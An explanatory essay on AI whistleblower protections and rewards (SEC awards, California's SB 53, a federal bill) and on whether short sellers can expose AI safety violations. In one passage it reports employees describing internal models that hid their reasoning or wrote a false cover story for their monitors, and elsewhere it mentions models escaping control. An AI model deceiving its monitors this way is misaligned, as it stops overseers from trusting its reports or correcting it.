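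The regulators had a better case in 2014 than they would have now, because most of the stronger studies came later. However, the health care comparison by Dyck and colleagues was already available and was evidence against their view. The regulators' point about protection has held up well. Kim received $24 million, but someone whose equally accurate report leads to no penalty receives nothing and may still lose their job.

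Britain has since moved toward rewards in some areas. In 2023 its competition authority raised the maximum payment for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, launched a scheme modeled partly on American practice. It offers 15 to 30% of the extra tax collected when a report brings in at least £1.5 million, though payment is at HMRC's discretion. Neither scheme pays for reports of ordinary misconduct at banks, the subject of the 2014 advice.

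### When the enforcer pays less

When a reward depends on a penalty, whistleblowers can count on it only as much as they can count on the agency to impose the penalty. The SEC's whistleblower awards fell from about $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $60 million in fiscal 2025, then partly recovered. The figures below come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026), except the number of people rewarded in the first three years, which comes from Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026). The SEC's fiscal year ends on September 30.

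| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips received | 18,000 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 26,000 |
| Total awards | $600 million | $255 million | $60 million | $158 million |
| People rewarded | 68 | 47 | 48 | 65 |
| Enforcement actions | 784 | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Money ordered, after adjustments | $4.9 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.86 billion |

Part of the fall is chance, since a single award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total. Timing also matters. The SEC paid out $170 million in fiscal 2025, mostly for awards it had granted earlier, and its staff recommended awards in 82 preliminary decisions that year. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, who now represents whistleblowers, saw "reason for cautious optimism" in the 2025 results, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026).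 The rebound in 2026 suggests he was at least partly right.

The agency also seems to have become stricter. Mondaq's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Slow Amid Record Denials and Heightened Scrutiny* (2025) reports that it refused awards in 31 consecutive orders between April and July 2025. Over the full fiscal year it denied claims by 275 people and rewarded 48. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) suggested that some claimants may have failed to follow the required procedures. Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, blamed the SEC, telling Wang that its small awards and "overly technical denials" were self-defeating. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents employees, pointed to a 17% cut in the agency's staff and the new administration's different priorities.

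Fewer enforcement cases cannot explain much of the 2025 drop, because awards usually come years after a tip and mostly reflect older cases. The fall in cases will affect future awards more. If the SEC collected all of the $860 million from 2026, and all of it came from cases that began with a whistleblower, the maximum awards would total $258 million. The real figure will be far lower, since many cases start in other ways.

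Awards recovered in 2026, but three whistleblowers received nearly 90% of the $88 million the SEC had awarded by August. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026), writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still called the agency's approach "stingy" but saw strong support for the program itself.

Lower awards have not yet led to fewer tips. Excluding those from the two people who sent thousands each, tips rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to 15,000 in 2025. Potential whistleblowers may not follow the SEC's annual award totals, or may care more about stopping the misconduct than about the money. But the tip count doesn't measure quality, and lower awards may still deter the senior insiders with the most to lose, who are most likely to ask a lawyer about their chances of an award.

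Qui tam suits depend less on whether the government chooses to act. A whistleblower can continue after the Justice Department declines to join, although the department's help makes a settlement much more likely. An NHTSA whistleblower cannot pursue a case alone. If the agency had accepted a recall from Hyundai and Kia without a cash penalty, Kim would have received nothing for the same documents.

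## Could an AI company employee report a danger safely today, and would a reward help?

Kim Gwang-ho received $24 million because Hyundai and Kia had broken a car safety law and paid a large penalty. An engineer who finds that an AI developer skipped a promised safety test has no comparable reward program, and may lose more than a salary by reporting it.

### What keeps staff quiet

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. By refusing, he risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The terms would have stopped him from criticizing OpenAI even on the basis of public facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI apologized and promised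 not to enforce those terms.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

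Equity can keep people quiet even if they never sign such an agreement. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000. An engineer with four years of equity still unvested (not yet theirs to keep) would have about $1 million to $1.3 million at stake. Even if the company didn't retaliate, an employee holding $1 million in shares would lose $100,000 if their report cut the share price by 10%.

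Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as tight-knit, so former colleagues may interview a whistleblower for their next job. Many staff also depend on employer-sponsored visas and may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* summarizes the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. Beiermeister had told colleagues that she opposed plans for sexually explicit conversations in ChatGPT, and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

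Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But even if OpenAI fired her for opposing the product, California's general whistleblower law would protect her only if she reasonably believed she was reporting a violation of the law. Her concern about child exploitation might have met that test more easily than her objection to a lawful adult product.

Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

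The researchers published a letter a week later, and OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers said the company had removed them because it put its corporate interests before safety, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also argued that the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

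Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the legal research group LawAI, wrote on X that he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the three had shared. But he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. His caution is reasonable because details of a developer's infrastructure could help an attacker steal its models. Still, OpenAI had invited in METR and Redwood Research only weeks earlier. An employee may be free to talk to an outside evaluator during an approved investigation, yet lose their job for having a similar conversation without approval.

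### What California protects

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. Employers may not punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The protection covers reports to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with the authority to investigate or correct the breach.

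SB 53 made this older law much more useful to AI staff. An engineer can now report a legal violation if a large developer skips a test promised in its framework, makes a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to report an incident that SB 53 covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can make these reports.

SB 53 also protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only when they come from a "covered employee". The act defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Courts may have to decide, and until they do, an engineer on another team can't be sure of being covered.

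The danger must also reach SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, even if it meets the damage threshold.

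Suppose a covered engineer at OpenAI had seen the June 27 alert and feared that the agents would attack another company. To use this protection, the engineer would have needed reasonable grounds to expect harm on that enormous scale. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect the employee.

Covered employees get fairly strong protection. If they show that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, which could matter a great deal to someone whose equity is still vesting. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the reporter every month.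 They must also share the reports and responses with directors every quarter, except that no director is shown allegations against them.

The state's penalty for retaliation is only up to $10,000 per violation, which Anthropic earned about every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The threat of a lawsuit for damages deters retaliation much more, but the employee has to bring the suit.

### Dangers that break no law

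*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

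OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. The sources were not a random sample, so the report doesn't establish what share of staff hold these views. But it shows that people inside both companies are worried enough to talk to a journalist, although California's whistleblower laws don't protect employees who do.

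Most of what they described is dangerous but unregulated. No state law forbids a company to train a model that its own researchers doubt they can control. If such a model deceived its developer, the developer might have to report the incident to the state, and an employee could then report a failure to do so. But a researcher who simply thinks the next training run is too risky would have to rely on the narrow catastrophic-risk rule.

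Even a protected report may not lead to action. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency services office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior. The public will learn little, because reports from covered employees are exempt from the public-records law, though the attorney general will publish an anonymized yearly summary from 2027.

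Some people resign and speak publicly. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, partly because, he said, the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Such a warning can attract attention without revealing trade secrets. A regulator trying to prove a violation needs more specific evidence, such as a test log or an internal message, which confidentiality agreements cover.

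Federal trade-secret law makes it harder to report a danger safely. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a 2016 law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a lawful danger may therefore be protected from dismissal under SB 53 but lack clear immunity for disclosing the technical details in the report.

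### Protection outside California

Illinois's AI law will add similar whistleblower duties in January 2027, including an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. SB 53 already requires all three, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* presents them as going beyond California. The important difference is in Illinois's general whistleblower law, which has no threshold of 50 casualties and protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

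New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general whistleblower law covers dangers to public health and safety and extends to contractors. An engineer in New York may therefore have broader protection than one in San Francisco. However, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, and their staff mostly work under its rules.

In the EU, the AI Act applies the general Whistleblowing Directive to people who report breaches of the act. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within 7 days and give substantive feedback within 3 months. The directive also protects family members, which would be useful in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a danger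 that breaks no American law may still breach the act. An engineer in California could report it to Brussels, but might have no protection at home for doing so.

### The federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could waive these rights. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, plus damages and double back pay.

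The bill covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues warn that a company could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, as a defense. They also criticize the bill for leaving out state AI laws. With no federal frontier AI law in place, a report that a developer broke its safety framework mainly concerns state law.

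The table compares California's rules with the federal bill for reports to an official body that the relevant law recognizes.

| Who reports what | Protected in California now? | Protected under the federal bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee: the company broke its own safety framework | Yes | Only if this also involved a serious danger or a breach of federal law |
| Covered employee: a lawful project could kill more than 50 people | Yes, if the danger arises in one of the three listed ways | Yes, if the company did not respond appropriately |
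| Employee outside that group: the same danger | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Covered employee: a lawful project could kill 20 people | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Contractor: the company broke its own safety framework | Probably not | Only if this also involved a serious danger or a breach of federal law |
| Outside evaluator: any of the above | No | No |

Neither California law nor the bill protects someone who goes to a journalist or a nonprofit. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch do not recommend this for the United States because American law has no precedent for it.

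In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes another draft, which combines whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state laws on model development. That could protect staff better but leave companies with fewer legal duties whose breach staff could report.

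### People the rules leave out

An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that removed them and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes had narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the protections given to employees who report lawbreaking, but contractors have reason to feel misled. Developers often use contractors to test safeguards, and that work brings problems to light.

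Outside evaluators are in an even weaker position. An evaluator might notice that a developer published only its favorable test results, or launched a model despite an alarming result. But the usual ban on punishing one's own employees doesn't protect the evaluator, who works for another organization. The developer could end the partnership or press the evaluator's employer to remove them. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to non-public AI systems or safety information under a written agreement. It would be sensible to make this change before the Illinois audits begin, because it would let an individual auditor report a problem that their firm preferred to ignore.

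Warning about dangers is part of a safety researcher's job, so employers in some states can argue that these warnings are ordinary work and don't count as whistleblowing. A law could close this loophole by protecting warnings that employees give as part of their job, which lawyers call "duty speech".

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases in their study at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Money played a part in 27% of them, but only one person may have acted for money alone.

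Between 57 and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because the public record was unclear in some cases. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30% of them, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57%, but 17 to 30% ended up better off.

Half of these whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside it. An AI company employee who does the same may be legally protected when complaining to a manager but not when later calling a reporter. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and about as many had feared retaliation.

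The sample includes only people who came forward and became famous for it, so it can't show how many others kept quiet or what would have persuaded them to speak up. The low figure for financial motives is also weak evidence against rewards, because only four people used a formal process that could have paid them.

Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would accept anonymous tips and pay a share of the penalty. They would consider a higher share than the SEC's 10 to 30%, because AI staff who report violations give up lucrative careers. The office would need enough people to sort the tips, and someone to advise employees who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. It could also offer special visas to foreign witnesses. Beri and Baker advise against starting with extreme rewards and penalties, since companies might use them as an argument against other rules,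 including audits.

### The reward arithmetic

California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework is $1 million per violation. If the state paid whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fine, as the SEC does, an engineer who exposed one violation would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from the maximum fine. At the median pay above, even $300,000 is only about one year's equity.

If the state also copied the SEC's rule that penalties must exceed $1 million, the engineer would receive nothing unless the attorney general proved at least two violations.

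Leaving conscience aside, reporting makes financial sense when

chance of a reward × reward > chance of losing equity × equity at stake.

An engineer with $1 million in unvested equity and a 50% chance of losing it if they report a danger has an expected loss of $500,000. If one report in five leads to a reward, which is close to the success rate of qui tam suits, a $300,000 reward is worth $60,000 on average. The reward would have to be $2.5 million to cover the expected loss, which would take a penalty of about $8.3 million if the whistleblower receives 30% of it. For someone with $2 million at stake, as Kokotajlo had, and the same odds, the penalty would have to be nearly $17 million.

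These probabilities are only illustrative, and the sum leaves out lost salary, legal fees and years of anxiety. An engineer who has already sold most of their shares would need a much smaller reward, as would one who could report anonymously. A reward that doesn't cover the whole loss might still be enough for someone who already wants to report for moral reasons.

An employee of an AI company could already seek a reward for reporting a safety violation if it was also another kind of offense. If a developer misled investors about safety, the SEC's program could apply, and SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. Lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers used those rules in 2024 to challenge the company's agreements. If a developer lied about its product to win a federal contract, an employee might be able to file a qui tam suit. But these programs reward evidence of harm to investors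 or taxpayers, so an engineer who found a dangerous model but no financial deception would not qualify.

### Larger penalties, a fund or replacement equity

The simplest change would be to raise the fines. Under SB 53's original $10 million maximum, a 30% reward would have been up to $3 million, enough for the engineer in the example. Gitau and colleagues suggest that companies pay up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for retaliation. If lawmakers applied that formula to safety violations, Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $680 million at its third-quarter rate of revenue, and a 30% reward would exceed $200 million. Lawmakers would probably want to cap rewards well below that. Larger fines would also deter violations directly, but whistleblowers would still depend on the attorney general to bring a case and win it, and they would still get no reward for reporting an unregulated danger.

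A fixed fund could also pay for those reports. If it paid $2.5 million for each report that officials had confirmed and that revealed a serious danger, with a limit of 10 a year, it would cost up to $25 million a year. If five large developers split that equally, Anthropic's share would be less than 40 minutes of its revenue. The fund could pay within months, without waiting for a trial.

But someone would have to decide which dangers were serious enough to reward, with no legal violation to guide them. Safety staff might also expect a bonus for finding problems they were already paid to find. The fund could limit this by paying only when the company had known about the danger and failed to act within, say, 30 days, with an exception for emergencies. There is little experience with such a fund in AI or elsewhere, so starting with a few awards would be wise.

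Replacing lost equity would address the fear of retaliation more directly. Gitau and colleagues would have the federal bill's double back pay explicitly include equity, because courts have disagreed about whether unvested shares count, and one court recently held that stock options were not wages. The law would also need a rule for valuing the shares. If an engineer lost 10,000 shares worth $100 each, and the price had tripled by the time of the judgment, the loss before doubling could be $1 million at the old price or $3 million at the new one. OpenAI's equity would be harder to value because its shares don't trade publicly.

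This remedy costs a company nothing unless it retaliates against the whistleblower. It also doesn't depend on a penalty for the underlying conduct, so it could protect someone who reports an unregulated danger, if the law covers such reports. It should probably come first. Its weakness is that an engineer has to prove retaliation, and no court can easily make other companies in a small industry hire them. A modest fund would help with these problems and with the months or years before a judgment. Higher fines are worth having for their own sake, but they are the slowest way to make reporting safer.

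### Why bug bounties don't fill the gap

Many technology companies, including AI developers, already offer bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws in a product, such as a security hole or a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The company sets the rules, receives the report and decides what to pay.

Someone who discovers that a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent might collect a bounty. But a bounty for product flaws does not cover evidence of the company's conduct, such as an employee's messages showing that managers knew about the flaw and launched the chatbot anyway. The company would also be the wrong recipient for those messages, because the same managers might decide what happens to them. Bounties are still useful because they help the company fix flaws that outsiders find, and a dated bounty report can later serve as evidence of when the company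 learned of a problem.

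## Can short sellers uncover safety violations at an AI company?

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI product might collect a bug bounty from the company. If the company's shares trade publicly, the researcher could instead sell them short, betting that their price will fall, and then publish the flaw. The researcher can profit from the short sale even if no regulator imposes a penalty.

### How a short sale works

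A short seller borrows shares, sells them at today's price and later buys the same number to return to the lender. Suppose an investor borrows 1,000 Anthropic shares and sells them at $97 each, close to the $97.17 at which, Mint reported, they ended their first day of trading. The sale brings in $97,000. If the lender charges a fee of 20% a year, keeping the shares for 60 days costs

$97,000 × 0.20 × 60/365 = about $3,190.

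If the price falls 10%, the investor buys the shares back for $87,300 and makes $9,700, or $6,510 after the fee. If the price rises 30%, buying them back costs $126,100, and the investor loses $32,290 including the fee. The price has to fall 3.3% before the investor makes any money. The investor can gain at most $97,000 before the fee, because a share price can't go below zero, but the possible loss has no limit.

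US brokers normally also require a deposit worth half the sale, here $48,500. The 30% rise would use up $29,100 of that deposit, and the broker would then ask for more money or close the position. An investor who is right about a company may therefore have to exit before the price falls. A rise of this size is realistic. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reports that the shares touched $123.20 on December 3, two weeks after the listing and 27% above the first day's close.

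Borrowing fees vary widely. IHS Markit's *Shorting IPO lockup expiration* reports that short sellers paid up to 30% to bet against Twitter before its early investors were allowed to sell in May 2014. The fee for SpaceX shares was 1.5% in July 2026, according to EquiLend's *SpaceX Bears Breach Orbit* (2026). At that rate, the 60-day fee in the example would be only about $240.

### Why some short sellers publish

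Most short sellers do not disclose their positions. An activist short seller investigates a company, sells its shares short and then publishes the evidence, usually disclosing the short position. The investigation may involve testing the company's products, reading court records and talking to former employees. If other investors believe the report and sell, the short seller can buy the shares back at a lower price, often within days.

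Short sellers who publish their findings can profit even if they don't have enough money to wait months for the share price to fall. *How constraining are limits to arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) studied 124 such campaigns by small investors in the United States between 2006 and 2011. After the reports appeared, more people looked up the companies' official filings, and existing shareholders sold. The companies lost a total of $14.8 billion in market value, or about $119 million per campaign.

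Larger investors do this too. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2023) identified 323 public campaigns by 53 hedge funds between 1996 and 2019. On average, the target's shares did 7% worse than expected from 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after. The gap was 10% when the shares were followed for 100 days afterwards, so the price did not recover. Specific accusations, such as a defective product, led to an average fall of 8%, compared with 3% for general complaints that the shares were overpriced.

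Later events, such as a regulator's fine, confirmed the accusations in 34% of these campaigns. Accusations in the other campaigns may also have been true, since some claims are hard to verify and regulators don't investigate everything. Appel and Fos found the campaigns through the press and a commercial database, so they may have missed some that attracted little attention and moved the stock price less.

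Anonymous attacks have a worse record. *Short and Distort* (2020), by Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts, examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks from 2010 to 2017. It found that share prices typically fell and then sharply recovered, and that suspicious options trading probably explained the pattern. An author who misleads readers under one pseudonym can start again under another. Appel and Fos found no sign of such manipulation among named hedge funds, which have reputations to protect. An anonymous claim that an AI company is hiding a dangerous model therefore deserves more suspicion than the same claim from a named firm with a good record.

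### Do short sellers expose or deter misconduct?

In the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues, short sellers exposed about one in seven of the frauds revealed by outsiders and employees. Many other short sellers seem to notice trouble without saying so publicly. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) found that unusual short selling in companies that had misrepresented their finances rose steadily over the 19 months before the public found out, especially when the misconduct was severe. The misconduct also came to light sooner when there was more short selling, though short sellers may have picked companies that were already about to be caught.

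An experiment by the SEC seemed to offer better evidence of cause and effect. Under the uptick rule and a similar rule on the Nasdaq exchange, investors could not sell a share short while its price was falling. From May 2005 to July 2007, the SEC suspended these rules for about 1,000 of 3,000 companies, choosing every third one from a list ordered by trading volume. *Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) reported that these companies manipulated their earnings less during the experiment and returned to their earlier levels of manipulation afterwards. They were also more likely to be caught for fraud that had begun before the experiment. If this is right, the threat of short selling can deter misconduct even at companies that no short seller attacks.

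Later work has weakened this result. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, found that researchers had used this experiment to test 434 outcomes and had reported 219 as statistically significant. Even if the experiment had changed nothing, about 22 of 434 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and researchers are less likely to publish the tests that fail. When Heath and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests, only about 10% of the results remained significant. The main estimate by Fang and colleagues is about 2.5 times its standard error, but the stricter threshold requires a ratio of at least 3.07 even for the first results from this experiment.

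Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, repeated the analysis with a larger sample and found no drop in earnings manipulation, no increase in the number of shares sold short and no effect on share prices. They also found no sign in the business press or in letters to the SEC that managers feared short sellers. In their *Internet Appendix*, they reproduced the original result using the original data but called it fragile. Fang and colleagues replied to an earlier draft of this criticism, and Black and colleagues responded to that reply.

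The critics have the better case, but their work doesn't show that short sellers fail to deter misconduct. The uptick rule typically delayed a short sale by minutes, so suspending it made little difference to someone who planned to hold a position for months. Because the experiment barely changed short selling, it can't tell us much about the effects of short selling. For the same reason, it is weak evidence for a more worrying claim from this research, that the companies cut their spending on workplace safety when short selling became easier.

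Companies that fight their short sellers often turn out to be overpriced. In *Go Down Fighting*, Lamont studied 266 companies that had threatened short sellers, acted against them or accused them of lying or breaking the law. Over the following year, the companies' shares trailed the market by about 2% a month.

### A shrinking and risky business

In July 2024, federal prosecutors charged Andrew Left, who publishes under the name Citron Research, with securities fraud. The SEC also sued him, alleging that he recommended trades in 23 companies and then quickly traded the other way, and that he and his firm made about $20 million by misleading readers. Left pleaded not guilty.

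The case worried other short sellers because many of them also buy back shares soon after publishing. Prosecutors would have good reason to punish someone who lied about a price target or a position. But if honest researchers fear prosecution for taking a quick profit, fewer will pay for long investigations.

Nathan Anderson closed his firm, Hindenburg Research, in January 2025. He said no particular threat had prompted the decision and described the work as all-consuming. Jim Chanos, whose firm Kynikos was among the most active in Appel and Fos's sample, had announced in 2023 that he was closing his main hedge funds.

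Hindenburg's report on the truck maker Nikola shows what AI users and investors might lose if short-selling firms disappear. In 2020 Hindenburg revealed that Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill so that it seemed to be driving under its own power. A jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. An AI company could make a similarly false claim about its safety controls, but the claim would be harder to disprove because the evidence would be in internal logs rather than on a public road.

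### Muddy Waters and the heart devices

The closest precedent for a short seller exposing a safety problem involved pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. In 2016 MedSec, a small cybersecurity company, found weaknesses in the devices and took its findings to the short seller Muddy Waters instead of reporting them privately to St. Jude. Under their agreement, MedSec would earn more if Muddy Waters's bet against St. Jude made money.

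Muddy Waters's report, published on August 25, 2016, described two kinds of attack, one that could make a device malfunction and one that could drain its battery. Both exploited weak security in the system that connected the implants to a transmitter in the patient's home. Muddy Waters predicted that St. Jude could lose almost half its revenue for about two years. The shares fell about 5% that day.

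St. Jude called the report false and misleading, and sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation in September. Researchers at the University of Michigan showed that error messages Muddy Waters had presented as signs of a successful attack also appeared when a working device was not properly plugged in. They considered the report inconclusive but didn't say it was wrong. The security firm Bishop Fox, working for the defendants, later reported that it had itself carried out attacks on the devices.

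In January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, confirmed that an attacker could alter a home transmitter and use it to drain an implant's battery or deliver inappropriate pacing or shocks. The agency knew of no patients who had been harmed. It advised patients to keep using the transmitter, and St. Jude released a software fix for the vulnerabilities.

Abbott, another medical device company, had completed its roughly $25 billion takeover of St. Jude a few days earlier. In a warning letter to Abbott that April, the FDA said that an outside assessment commissioned by St. Jude in 2014 had identified security hazards, and that the company had not properly accounted for the findings. In August 2017 the agency announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients kept their implants but had to visit a clinic for a software update.

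The short sellers were right about the security weakness but greatly overestimated how much it would hurt the company. St. Jude did not lose half its revenue, and the takeover went ahead. The regulator might have caught the problem without Muddy Waters, but the public report put pressure on St. Jude, which had known about related hazards for at least two years.

### Should anyone trade on a flaw before it is fixed?

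Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the company time, often 90 days, to fix it before they publish. Muddy Waters and MedSec did not give St. Jude that time. Patients could not easily switch to another pacemaker, so many faced months of worry about a device they depended on. The report could also have helped attackers, although Muddy Waters left out technical details. Because the short sellers would profit only if St. Jude's share price fell, they had a reason to exaggerate the danger.

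MedSec defended its decision by arguing that St. Jude had a history of ignoring security problems and might have tried to keep the findings quiet. The 2014 assessment makes that argument more persuasive than it seemed at first. The bet also paid for research that nobody else had funded. But Muddy Waters and MedSec could have served patients better by giving the FDA the details early enough for it to prepare advice.

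Trading on a flaw in an AI model could be more or less dangerous than this, depending on the flaw. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can often tighten a filter within days, without any clinic visits. But if the flaw helps users make a biological weapon, a few days may be enough to cause serious harm. And if the company has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A responsible short seller could publish proof that a safeguard fails while giving the method only to the company and the authorities.

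An early private warning would often reduce the short seller's profit. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in *Feedback Effects and the Limits to Arbitrage*, show that even without a warning, trading on bad news can reduce this profit, because managers can learn from the trading and correct the problem, which makes the company more valuable. Investors may therefore decide not to trade on bad news. This gives short sellers the least reason to look for the AI safety problems that are easiest to fix.

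### When is a safety violation worth shorting?

Shorting an AI company over a safety violation is worthwhile only if exposing the violation would lower the profits that investors expect from the company. Exposing a violation may not lower them, even if the violation is extremely dangerous to the public.

Suppose an investigation costs $1 million and the short seller bets $50 million. At a 20% annual fee, borrowing the shares for 60 days costs another $1.64 million. The share price must fall by an average of 5.3% for the short seller to break even. If there is a one-in-three chance that investors believe the report, the price has to fall by about 16% when they do. At SpaceX's 1.5% fee, the price would have to fall by an average of 2.2%.

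For a company worth $1 trillion, 5.3% is $53 billion. Volkswagen's roughly $20 billion in US penalties and settlements would be only 2% of such a company's value. If Anthropic lost three months of revenue at the latest rate, the $17 billion would be 1.7%. To cause a 5.3% fall, a report would have to change what investors expect for years to come, for example by convincing them that large customers would leave or that governments would restrict the company's models. Investors sometimes overreact, and a short seller can profit from that, but the chance of an overreaction is a poor basis for an expensive investigation.

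The table gives a rough judgment of which discoveries might be worth a short seller's time.

| Discovery | Probable effect on profits | Worth shorting? |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a promised test, with no visible harm | A small fine, and possibly an earlier launch | No |
| Users can get past a filter | The company repairs it, and a few customers complain | Rarely |
| The company lied to large customers about its security | Lost contracts and lawsuits | Possibly |
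| An internal model escaped control, and regulators may halt new releases | Years of slower growth | Yes |

Some violations even increase expected profits. Investors who learn that a company skipped a test to launch early may conclude that its managers are determined to stay ahead. If investors read that a model is alarmingly good at hacking, they may conclude that the company leads its competitors.

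### What worries investors about AI companies

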